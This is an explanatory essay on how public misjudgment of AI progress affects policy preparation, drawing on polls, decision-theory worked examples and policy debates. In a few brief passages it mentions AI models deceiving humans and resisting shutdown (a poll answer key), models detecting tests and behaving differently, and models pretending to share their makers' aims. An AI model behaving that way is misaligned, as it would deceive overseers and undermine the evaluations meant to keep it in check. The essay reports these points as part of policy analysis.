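# What happens when the public under- or overestimates AI progress: consequences for democratic preparation

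## What it means to under- or overestimate AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that perform tasks that once needed human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or reading a medical scan. The current wave of public interest began in November 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary language. By February 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Most of the consequences people hope for or fear have not happened yet, so voters and legislators have to act on forecasts.

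People underestimate AI progress when they believe AI is less capable, or advancing more slowly, than it is. They overestimate it when they believe AI is more capable than it is, or will change society sooner than it will. Miscalibration is a systematic gap, in either direction, between what people expect and what happens. These errors matter for democratic preparation, which is what voters, workers, legislatures and public bodies do before a change arrives, such as passing laws, building safety nets, retraining workers and hiring technical staff into government. Some writers argue that the public underestimates AI and will be unprepared for it. Others argue that the public and its leaders overestimate AI, and that this leads to panic, premature laws and wasted money.

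### Capability, pace and impact

Talk of "underestimating AI" conflates beliefs about what AI can do now (capability), how fast it is improving (pace), and how soon it will change jobs and society (impact). Someone can judge capability and pace correctly and still misjudge impact, because impact also depends on factors such as AI's price, firms' willingness to reorganise around it, and what the law and customers will accept.

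Suppose an accountant tried a chatbot in 2023, saw it get a sum wrong, and still thinks AI cannot do reliable arithmetic. She has also read about layoffs and expects half the offices in her city to be empty within two years. She underestimates AI's capability and very probably overestimates its impact. If a friend showed her what current systems can do, that would correct the first mistake but might well make the second worse.

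Mixtures of this kind are not rare. YouGov interviewed 1,099 US adult citizens for *AI* (2026) between 31 March and 2 April. Only 34% said that AI was already better than professionals at creating software, yet 64% thought that advances in AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States, and 61% thought that AI would affect society a lot. Since 66% did not say that AI was already better at creating software, at least about 30% of the sample must have expected fewer jobs without saying so. (The figure is approximate because each respondent rated a random 15 of the 22 tasks on the list.) Expecting fewer jobs is not an error in itself, and the question set no date, but these respondents did not base their expectation on a belief that AI is already better than professional programmers.

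The poll also indirectly measures how fast people expect AI to improve, because respondents rated how well AI will do the same tasks in ten years. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has answers to the ten-year question from the previous August. The table adds together respondents who rated AI "much better" or "somewhat better" than people who do the task professionally.

| Task | AI better now (April 2026) | AI better in a decade (April 2026) | AI better in a decade (August 2025) |
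|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% | 57% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% | 44% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% | 34% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% | 32% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% | 23% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% | 17% |

Taken literally, the 2026 answers imply that AI will hardly improve at programming over a decade and will get slightly worse at translation. Part of this may be an artefact of the survey design. The published 2026 results list the question about today before the question about the future, while the 2025 results list them in the reverse order, and people who have just rated AI once may simply repeat their rating. YouGov also changed how many tasks each respondent rated. Even so, these figures show little sign that the public expects rapid improvement.

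Poll questions about the pace of AI can measure past expectations or preferences rather than forecasts. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, 51% said that AI was developing faster than they had expected and 8% said more slowly. About half therefore reported having underestimated the pace in the past, which doesn't show what they expect next. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% thought AI was advancing "too quickly", a preference about speed that someone can hold whatever they forecast.

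By late 2026, the strongest AI systems often complete, on their own, software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, a 2026 essay by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, cites figures from the research group METR on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. The 24% who told YouGov that AI was worse than professionals at creating software therefore seem to underestimate it, though "creating software" could mean anything from writing a short script to building a bank's payment system.

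### Denial and haste

Bregman compares left-leaning intellectuals and journalists who are sceptical of AI to opponents of climate action, who retreated from one position to the next. Those opponents first denied that the planet was warming, then said that humans were not the cause, then that the damage would be mild, and finally that the cure would cost too much. The AI sceptics began by saying that language models merely imitate text. When the models began to pass difficult tests, the sceptics said that no serious business used them, and when businesses did, they said that the industry was a financial bubble. Meanwhile, the models kept getting more capable. In Bregman's view, even a crash would not prove the sceptics right, because the data centres and models would remain, much as the tracks remained after the railway manias of the nineteenth century.

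Bregman argues that denial is harmful because it removes from politics the people most likely to insist on democratic control. He lists dangers from biological weapons and hacking, but calls the loss of bargaining power the deepest. On his account, rulers granted rights because they needed their subjects' taxes, labour and military service. If machines supply the work, their owners will need other people less, and those people will have less bargaining power. If he is right, citizens who wait for certainty would be trying to pass laws after losing the leverage that makes legislators listen. He rejects a moratorium because he thinks it would only move data centres to other countries. He wants AI expertise inside government, international agreements modelled on nuclear treaties, and faster building of computing capacity in democracies, especially in Europe.

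His evidence of denial comes from opinion articles by well-known thinkers and from news coverage, so it is evidence about an educated minority and only weak evidence about voters. He also suspects that many sceptics tried a chatbot once in 2023 and never tried one again. A YouGov poll from July 2026 is consistent with this suspicion. People who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to rate AI above humans at questions requiring facts, complex reasoning or creativity. The poll cannot show whether using AI raises people's estimate of it or people who already think highly of AI use it more.

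People can argue against haste and still think AI is powerful. In *The AI Future*, a commentary on the libertarian Cato Institute's website, Kevin Frazier (2026) grants that AI has advanced past what technologists expected. Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, objects that extreme forecasts of AI's impact, both utopian and catastrophic, have taken over public debate. He points to Senate sessions on existential risk, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission who put the odds of an AI cataclysm at around 15%, and legislators "captivated" by reports that AI would become ungovernable by 2027.

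Frazier thinks that forecasts of doom or abundance divert limited public attention and legislative time to edge cases. He thinks they also create pressure to "do something", which favours measures with easy appeal, such as robot taxes, and can override freedoms that should be protected even from popular laws. Citizens become less willing to act, because those who expect doom feel powerless and those who expect abundance wait for it to arrive. Meanwhile, the work that determines how a society adapts goes undone, including work on government procurement, professional licensing, retraining agencies, rules of evidence in court, and how schools teach writing. Frazier wants governments to run pilot programmes and write laws with expiry dates and compulsory reviews, so that they can drop what fails.

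Frazier does not show that alarm leads to bad law, which is the weak spot in his case. His examples are mostly of things people said, and he names no statute that resulted from an exaggerated forecast.

Bregman and Frazier disagree less about the technology than their tone suggests. Both accept that capability has grown fast, and both want more competent public institutions. They disagree about AI's impact. Bregman sees a real chance that the next five to ten years will be among the wildest in human history, while Frazier expects adjustment to take a decade, if not several. A poll showing that people underrate today's models would therefore support Bregman's complaint but have no bearing on Frazier's.

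### When the public expects advanced AI

General polls give little sign that the public is complacent about AI's impact. In June 2026, 71% of American adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Stanford HAI (2026) notes that experts are less pessimistic about jobs than the public but forecast much faster adoption, which is another sign that beliefs about pace and impact are separate.

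The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It found that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. Many people who build AI would call those timelines short, so of the results on timing, this one fits least well with the claim that the public underestimates AI progress.

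A Swedish survey, reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), points the other way. Of 4,046 randomly sampled adults invited between June and October 2024, 1,026 completed it. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots able to perform all types of jobs as well as humans, which the paper treats as artificial general intelligence (AGI). About 13% expected this within ten years. Yet more respondents, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, and 40.9% expected a very large increase in unemployment.

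Country and date explain some of the difference between the two surveys' results, but the questions also differed a great deal. Bryson Gillette ran the American poll, and its slides, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), reproduce what respondents read. They read a description of expert-level AI, which said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were actively working on it, and another of superhuman AI, which in the view of many AI researchers could follow within months or even weeks. Respondents then chose from a scale that began with "already exists", "1-2 years" and "3-5 years", so the 49% for expert-level AI may include people who thought it had already arrived. The Swedes had to answer yes or no, with no "not sure" option, before they were asked for a date, and the researchers counted every "no" as "never".

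The choice of milestone matters as much as the scale. "All types of jobs" is a demanding one because it includes work such as nursing, plumbing and ministry. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of full automation of every occupation only by 2116. A change of wording moved the specialists' estimate by almost seventy years, so it can move the public's too.

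Forecasts are hard to check when a poll leaves its terms undefined. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that tracks American attitudes to AI, asked about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence without explaining any of them. The median forecasts were two years for AGI and five years for each of the others. Whether the AGI forecast came true in 2025 depends on what each respondent took the term to mean. People also gave short forecasts some years before ChatGPT, when they had far less to base them on. The American respondents in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* gave a 54% likelihood that within ten years machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. A short timeline in a poll therefore need not reflect close attention to the technology.

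Polls from 2026 do not settle what the public expects of AI. When YouGov asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people "eventually", 10% said it already was, 44% called it likely and 27% unlikely. A more informative YouGov question asked about software, where AI is unusually strong, and 55% thought AI would at least equal professionals within ten years. That is hard to reconcile with half the country expecting expert performance across a wide range of tasks within two years. Many respondents probably have no settled forecast and form one in response to the question they are asked.

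### From belief to preparation

Both arguments assume that people's beliefs about AI shape what a country does about it. They assume that these beliefs produce concern, which leads to demand for policy, then legislation, and finally preparation. Bregman fears that this process never starts, because people who do not believe in the technology see nothing to prepare for. Frazier fears that it starts from an exaggerated belief and leads to laws that prepare nobody.

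The connection between public expectations and preparation can break at any step. People may expect AI to destroy jobs but worry little about their own. They may worry and still have no particular policy in mind. Demand for regulation is currently widespread, with 75% of YouGov's respondents wanting AI "somewhat" or "much" more regulated. But legislatures respond to salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters relative to other issues, and people can favour regulation without ever changing their vote over it. A law may also pass without the staff or money to carry it out. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Officials can also prepare without public demand by acting on their own forecasts.

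The available evidence tests one link at a time between what people believe about AI and how they respond. The Sentience Institute inferred that people who expect AGI within five years will be more supportive of AI legislation, but its survey did not test this. Bryson Gillette came closer to testing it by scoring respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% regarded possible human extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. High scorers also supported regulation more strongly.

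This supports Bregman's assumption that people who better understand AI's capabilities are more concerned about it. It does not show that teaching people about AI would make them more concerned, because high scorers were also older, richer and better educated. The firm's answer key also counts deceiving humans and resisting shutdown among the things AI can already do, and respondents who already worry about AI are more likely to get those items right. Self-described experts and daily users, meanwhile, were among the groups most open to unrestricted development.

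## Is it worse to prepare too early or too late?

Bregman and Frazier disagree about how soon AI will change society, and governments have to act before anyone can know who is right. A government that prepares for rapid change wastes money and may leave bad laws behind if the change never comes. If it doesn't prepare and the change does come, people suffer losses it could have prevented. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to compare the two mistakes.

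### A worked example

Suppose a government could build a payment system able to support millions of office workers if AI put them out of work within a year or two. The system costs $1 billion. If the layoffs come, it prevents $20 billion of losses, such as repossessed homes and failed local businesses. If they do not come, it has no use. Call the chance of rapid change p, the loss that the measure would avoid B, and its cost C. On average, building the system now is worth p × B − C, so the government should build it if

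p × B > C

If p is 10%, the expected gain from building now is 0.1 × $20 billion − $1 billion = $1 billion. The system is worth building even though the government will probably never use it, and a decade without using it would not prove that building it was a mistake.

This compares building now with never building, but the government could also wait. Suppose that a few years of waiting would reveal for certain whether the layoffs are coming, but that a system built late would prevent only half the losses that one built now would. The government would then pay for the system only in the 10% of cases where workers need it. Waiting is worth 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9, slightly less than building now. If the late system would prevent 70% of those losses instead, waiting is worth 0.1 × (14 − 1) = 1.3, which is more than building now.

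A little algebra shows where the balance tips. Waiting saves the cost C if rapid change does not come, which has a probability of 1 − p. If rapid change does come, waiting forfeits some share of the benefit, which we can call d. As long as a late system would still be worth its cost, acting now is therefore better than waiting if

p × d × B > (1 − p) × C

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9. The left-hand side is 1.0 if delay reduces the benefit by half and 0.6 if delay reduces it by 30%. The two sides are equal when the reduction is 45%.

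By the same formula, if delay forfeits half the benefit, building now is better whenever p is above about 9%. A country that puts the chance at 2% when it is really 30% will wait, losing $2.3 billion on average. A country that makes the opposite mistake will build, losing about $0.8 billion on average. But a country that puts the chance at 30% when it is really 12% will still make the right choice. A forecasting error leads to a bad decision only when the estimate and the true chance fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which differs for each measure.

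The answer depends largely on how long a measure takes to put in place. A legislature can raise an existing benefit within weeks, so it loses little by waiting to see whether workers need the money. Training inspectors or negotiating a treaty takes years, and a government that starts when the need is obvious will finish late. Reversibility also matters, because a measure that is easy to undo does less harm if the forecast is wrong. A government can therefore be right to start one AI policy now and postpone another based on the same forecast.

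### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from learning more before making a choice that is hard to undo. The idea comes partly from the economics of conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land. A country that preserves a wilderness can still build on it later, but it can't restore the wilderness after building. If people may learn in the meantime how much they value the land, preserving it has extra value that a calculation based only on today's best guess leaves out. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is something to learn and a real opportunity to learn it.

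The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment in a 1994 book. A firm that can postpone building a factory may do better to wait, even if the factory looks profitable today. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two ideas are related, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) works out the exact relation. Arrow and Fisher measure the value of learning, given that one waits, while Dixit and Pindyck measure the net value of waiting when learning is possible.

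For the payment system, being able to learn is worth $0.9 billion to a government that waits, because that is the average saving from not building a useless system. This value is the same whether delay forfeits 30% or 50% of the benefit. But waiting comes out $0.3 billion ahead of building now if delay forfeits 30%, and $0.1 billion behind if it forfeits 50%. So even if a politician is right that "we will know more in three years", that may not be a good reason to wait.

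Sometimes people also learn less by waiting than they hope. If the government learned nothing during the delay, a late system that prevented half the losses would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so waiting would have gained nothing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) distinguish uncertainty that further observation can remove from uncertainty that it mostly cannot. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled the matter. But more observation is unlikely to settle an estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade.

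Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment resembles the asteroid, in that research could show the true risk is zero. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and it could be catastrophic if the system is powerful. If they are right about the resemblance, there is a good case for funding the research before restricting the technology, provided the answer comes in time.

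### Harms and laws can both lock in

In Arrow and Fisher's example, irreversibility is a reason for caution about development. The same reasoning might seem to support regulating AI early. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) counts a change in society as "practically irreversible" if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. The paper describes how technology can cause such changes. People may come to depend on a product that is embedded in daily life, or the technology may permanently change incentives, as nuclear weapons did for conflicts between great powers. The loss of bargaining power that Bregman fears would be a harm of this sort.

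But laws can also become hard to reverse. Companies spend money to comply with them, agencies grow up around them, and firms that have adapted may lobby to keep them. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, modelled a case where the damage is irreversible and the policy against it also has costs that nobody can recover. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* explains that lasting damage favours acting sooner, while a lasting policy favours acting later or doing less. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often have the larger effect. This finding concerns environmental policy, and nobody has shown that it holds for AI, but it is a reason not to assume that irreversibility always favours early action.

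Early AI rules can become outdated. Some require extra safeguards for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers have since learned to improve models by letting them use more computing power when answering, which a threshold based on training may miss. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about rules that declare a whole field, such as insurance or hiring, "high-risk", since AI within one field may make decisions that change people's lives or merely turn scanned forms into text. They also object to rules that classify decisions as either automated or not, because these discourage firms from trying new kinds of human oversight that fall in between.

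The table varies the worked example to show how much this matters. The value of B is always $20 billion and the chance of rapid change is always 10%. The last column gives the chance of rapid change above which acting now is better than waiting.

| Measure | Acting now ($bn) | Waiting ($bn) | Threshold for acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1; delay forfeits half the benefit | +1.00 | +0.90 | 9% |
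| Costs 1; delay forfeits 30% | +1.00 | +1.30 | 14% |
| Costs 1, half of it recoverable if no rapid change comes; delay forfeits 30% | +1.45 | +1.30 | 8% |
| Costs 4 because nobody can repeal it; delay forfeits half | −2.00 | +0.60 | 29% |
| Costs 0.1; delay forfeits half | +1.90 | +0.99 | 1% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the government can get some of its money back, and that difference reverses the answer. This supports the expiry dates and compulsory reviews that Frazier wants. They limit the harm from a mistaken early law, so they strengthen the case for passing laws early, although Frazier mainly wants them for another reason. However, a law with an expiry date can lapse just before people need it.

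### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with any new technology. While a technology is young, society can still change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are visible, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. In the terms of the worked example, a government that waits gets a better estimate of p, but d and C rise.

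In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should build the capacity to govern transformative AI now, so that they have more choices later. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Earlier technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use, but Winter and Bullock observe that advances in AI come within months. Governments may therefore have little time between learning that a rule is needed and finding that it is too late.

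In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman treat timing as a choice of how fast to adopt a new technology. In their formal model, the technology raises productivity in many sectors but brings risks of misuse, which society learns about over time. They find that society should adopt it gradually, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason for slower adoption, because the potential harm also grows faster and slower adoption leaves more time to learn about the risks before much of the economy depends on the technology.

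Firms do not bear all of the damage they might cause, so in the model they do not adopt the technology at the pace that is best for society. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough to correct this. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the two economists tentatively favoured a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors. Their result depends on an assumption about damage that nobody can yet check. But it shows that the advice to "wait and see" is ambiguous, because firms can keep adopting AI while a legislature waits to regulate, and their adoption may be the choice that is hard to undo. Someone who wants society to learn before it commits may therefore have to support early regulation.

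Two other models suggest ways to act without a good forecast. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for rules that work tolerably well however a developer learns about its technology, and judges each rule by its worst case. The best rule by this test can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on the amount of experimentation. This resembles a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms may try new products within limits a regulator sets.

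In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards works better in many cases than restricting them beforehand, though the best approach depends on how large the possible harm is relative to the technology's benefits. Liability is attractive because only the firm has to make forecasts. It works less well if the harm is larger than the firm could pay for. It also requires a court to establish who caused the harm, which Bengio and colleagues note can be difficult when a model's developer, the maker of an application and the user share responsibility.

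### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned report by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations.

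This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but the report explains in more detail why evidence arrives slowly. Developers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output. Companies keep much of what they know about training data and safety problems private, and they have more capable models in-house than outsiders can study. Tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in real use. Some models can now tell when they are being tested and behave differently, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve from month to month.

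All of this weakens the assumption in the worked example that a few years of waiting would reveal the truth. It also strengthens the case for gathering evidence early. Rules that make companies report incidents or disclose their safety tests cost relatively little and make any later waiting more informative. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, but that the measures are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

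### The case for preparing early

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue for early preparation in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They consider what would happen if AI took over most research and produced a century of technological progress in a decade. They put the chance of such an "intelligence explosion" this century above 50% and think it could easily start in the next ten years.

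They partly accept the objection that preparation is pointless because a superintelligent AI could solve our problems for us, as long as we can control it. They see little sense in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon search much faster, and they would leave most preparation for advanced nanotechnology until later. But they think other problems cannot wait.

A problem may arrive before the AI that could help with it. A group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and the group would then control the more advanced AI too. Countries may also set lasting precedents before the intelligence explosion begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Other measures, such as negotiating treaties or replacing people in office, take a long time,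 and AI would not necessarily speed them up.

Their most original argument is about bargains that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China both think they might be first to build superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so they could agree in advance to share. After one of them has won, it has no reason to make the deal. In the terms of the worked example, delay forfeits the entire benefit, so waiting is worth nothing however much one learns. (The agreement would still need some way to bind the winner, which MacAskill and Moorhouse accept is very difficult.)

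They also argue that much of the preparation is cheap, so little is lost if the intelligence explosion never happens. They compare it to home insurance, which it is too late to buy once a fire has started. The comparison helps explain why to prepare early, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend. Insurers can set premiums because they know roughly how many houses burn down each year, and there is no such record for intelligence explosions. The case for early preparation is therefore much stronger for measures that cost little, such as letting civil servants use advanced AI or paying more for AI experts in government, than for expensive restrictions.

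### Resilience under either forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, with people remaining in control. They still want governments to act now to build resilience, meaning the ability to limit the damage from unexpected events. Some of the measures they consider protect institutions that matter whatever happens, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Others build knowledge and capacity through research on risks, transparency from developers, technical expertise in government and public understanding of AI. A third group consists of specific protections, such as early-warning systems, compulsory accident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers.

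Narayanan and Kapoor call these three groups "no regret" policies because they would help under either forecast. The fourth group includes promoting competition and the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify. These measures would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

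This list overlaps considerably with Forethought's. Both papers recommend more expertise in government, more research and better information for decision-makers, despite very different forecasts. When measures help under either forecast, it matters less whether the public believes the right one. But calling them "no regret" overlooks the limits on money and legislative time. A parliament that spends a year on AI whistleblowers cannot use that year for other work. Resilience might also fall short if change is as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

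The forecast matters most for measures that help in one future and do harm in the other. Licensing, for example, would restrict who may build the most powerful models. If superintelligence is near, this would help because governments could more easily watch a small number of developers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, licensing would concentrate power in a few companies, and a single flaw in a widely used model could affect everyone who depends on it. A compromise between the two views doesn't help, because a partial licensing system might fail to contain a superintelligence and still reduce competition.

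Such harm makes a false alarm more expensive. Suppose licensing costs $1 billion to run, prevents $20 billion of losses if rapid change comes, and does $3 billion of harm if it does not. With a 10% chance of rapid change, the expected value of introducing it now is 0.1 × (20 − 1) − 0.9 × (3 + 1) = −1.7, a loss of $1.7 billion. Someone who put the chance at 30% would calculate an expected gain of $2.9 billion. People who disagree about timelines can therefore reach opposite conclusions about licensing, though their disagreement barely affects the case for whistleblower protection.

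### If-then commitments

A possible compromise is to agree now on what to do later. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes commitments that take effect only when a model gains a specified ability. A developer agrees in advance which safeguards it must have by then, and has to delay if they are not ready.

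His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is a model that could guide someone without deep expertise through making a weapon capable of mass casualties, with a substantial chance of success. A developer with such a model could release it only if even determined users would reliably fail to get this help from it. The developer would also have to secure the model well enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. If it could do neither, it should not release or even keep the model.

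Researchers could test whether a model has reached the tripwire by asking novices to carry out harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the difficult steps, with and without the model's help. Because this is slow and expensive, developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to manage the real task, but one that does well needs closer study. The commitment can take effect at that point, before it is clear that the model has reached the tripwire.

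This approach appeals to people with opposite forecasts. Those who expect dangerous AI soon expect the safeguards to take effect soon, while those who expect it late or not at all expect to pay for little more than testing. It also shortens the lead time. In the payment system example, the government could spend $0.2 billion to design the system, pass the law and agree on what level of layoffs would activate it. If this reduces the share of the benefit lost to delay from half to a fifth, the plan is worth 0.1 × (16 − 1) − 0.2 = $1.3 billion, compared with $1.0 billion for building the whole system now and $0.9 billion for simply waiting.

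Legislatures could use the same approach more widely. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes a proposed "blueprint" that would match particular AI capabilities or demonstrated harms to policy responses in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest declaring that an intelligence explosion has begun when AI does 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. They worry that each advance may seem modest by itself, so people may never agree that something serious is happening.

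Karnofsky acknowledges that nobody can completely rule out a dangerous capability that the tests missed. The approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, such as the gradual loss of jobs or public trust. He also did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long.

That last doubt proved justified. The AI company Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed. Anthropic had implied that it would pause if it could not keep catastrophic risks acceptably low, but it removed this commitment in February 2026, in a new version that Karnofsky himself led the work on. Williams and Freund explain the company's reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic paused while its competitors continued, less careful companies might take the lead. The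 old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause, and they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not have fulfilled. But they fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without offering anything in return.

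A law that bound every developer in a country would remove the fear of falling behind domestic competitors, though not foreign ones. Someone independent would still need to decide whether a model had reached the threshold. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises another problem. It considers triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI system that pretends to share its makers' aims, and argues that models have already met or nearly met them without any pause. The argument relies on triggers chosen in hindsight, but people might well find reasons to dismiss a trigger once honouring it would mean giving up a lot.

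### Are the costs plainly lopsided?

Whether it is worse to prepare too early or too late depends on the measure. People who fear underestimation often think being late is obviously worse, because preparing for nothing wastes some money while failing to prepare could be a catastrophe. The original payment system fits this description. If the government waits and the layoffs come, the delay causes $10 billion of avoidable losses, and if it builds the system and they don't come, it wastes $1 billion. But this ten-to-one ratio comes entirely from the numbers chosen for the example. The ratio is two and a half to one for the measure that costs $4 billion because nobody can repeal it, and if a measure did enough harm when AI progress was slow, preparing too early would be worse.

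Nobody has reliable numbers to replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this whole method for AI risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophes have neither a record nor a precise model. Forecasters' estimates therefore often differ by orders of magnitude. It is just as hard to measure the benefits a society gives up by restricting AI, or the harm of limiting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

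A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 quadrillion has an expected cost of $1 billion. Anyone who can persuade a government to include a large enough loss in its calculations can therefore justify almost any measure, however unlikely the danger. An opponent of regulation could use the same reasoning to argue that governments should never regulate AI, by claiming a tiny chance that regulation would prevent a cure for all disease and assigning an enormous value to that cure.

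A government that refuses to estimate the chance of rapid change still has to choose, however. If it declines to build the original payment system, it is acting as if that chance were below 9%. It is often more useful to ask how likely rapid change would have to be for a measure to be worth taking now, and then to check how much the answer changes under different assumptions. Suppose that half the benefit still disappears with delay, but that B is only $5 billion instead of $20 billion. For the measure that costs $0.1 billion, the threshold rises from 1% to about 4%, which many sceptics could still accept. For the law that nobody can repeal, it rises from 29% to 80%. A late version of that law would cost $4 billion and prevent only $2.5 billion of losses, so a government that waited would never pass it, and the choice is between acting now and doing nothing.

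## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, an error called exponential growth bias. If AI improves this way, voters and officials deciding whether to prepare early may expect too little progress, even when they know how fast AI has been improving.

### How large the error is

Wagenaar and Sagaria described the bias in 1975, after asking people to continue series of numbers that stood for growing pollution. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives an example of such a series, in which an index rises from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1975. At the same rate of growth, it would reach 22,026 in 1980, which many people find hard to believe.

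People expected the series to keep growing by a constant factor, but they used a factor that was far too small. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, express this as a formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as though the factor were roughly e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. The pollution index grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, every year, so b is 1. Someone with a β of 0.2 uses a factor of only 1.22 and, starting from 148, expects about 400 in 1980.

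Showing people more of the series did not improve their answers. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) note in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* that people also show the bias when they are paid for accurate answers, and when they have more mathematical skill or experience of growing quantities. Those who understand exponential growth least are particularly confident in their forecasts.

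The bias also affects people's finances. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate this implied. If the total is $1,200, the true annual rate is about 35%, because each instalment reduces the debt and the borrower owes on average only a little over half of the $1,000 during the year. Someone who overlooks this might say 20%.

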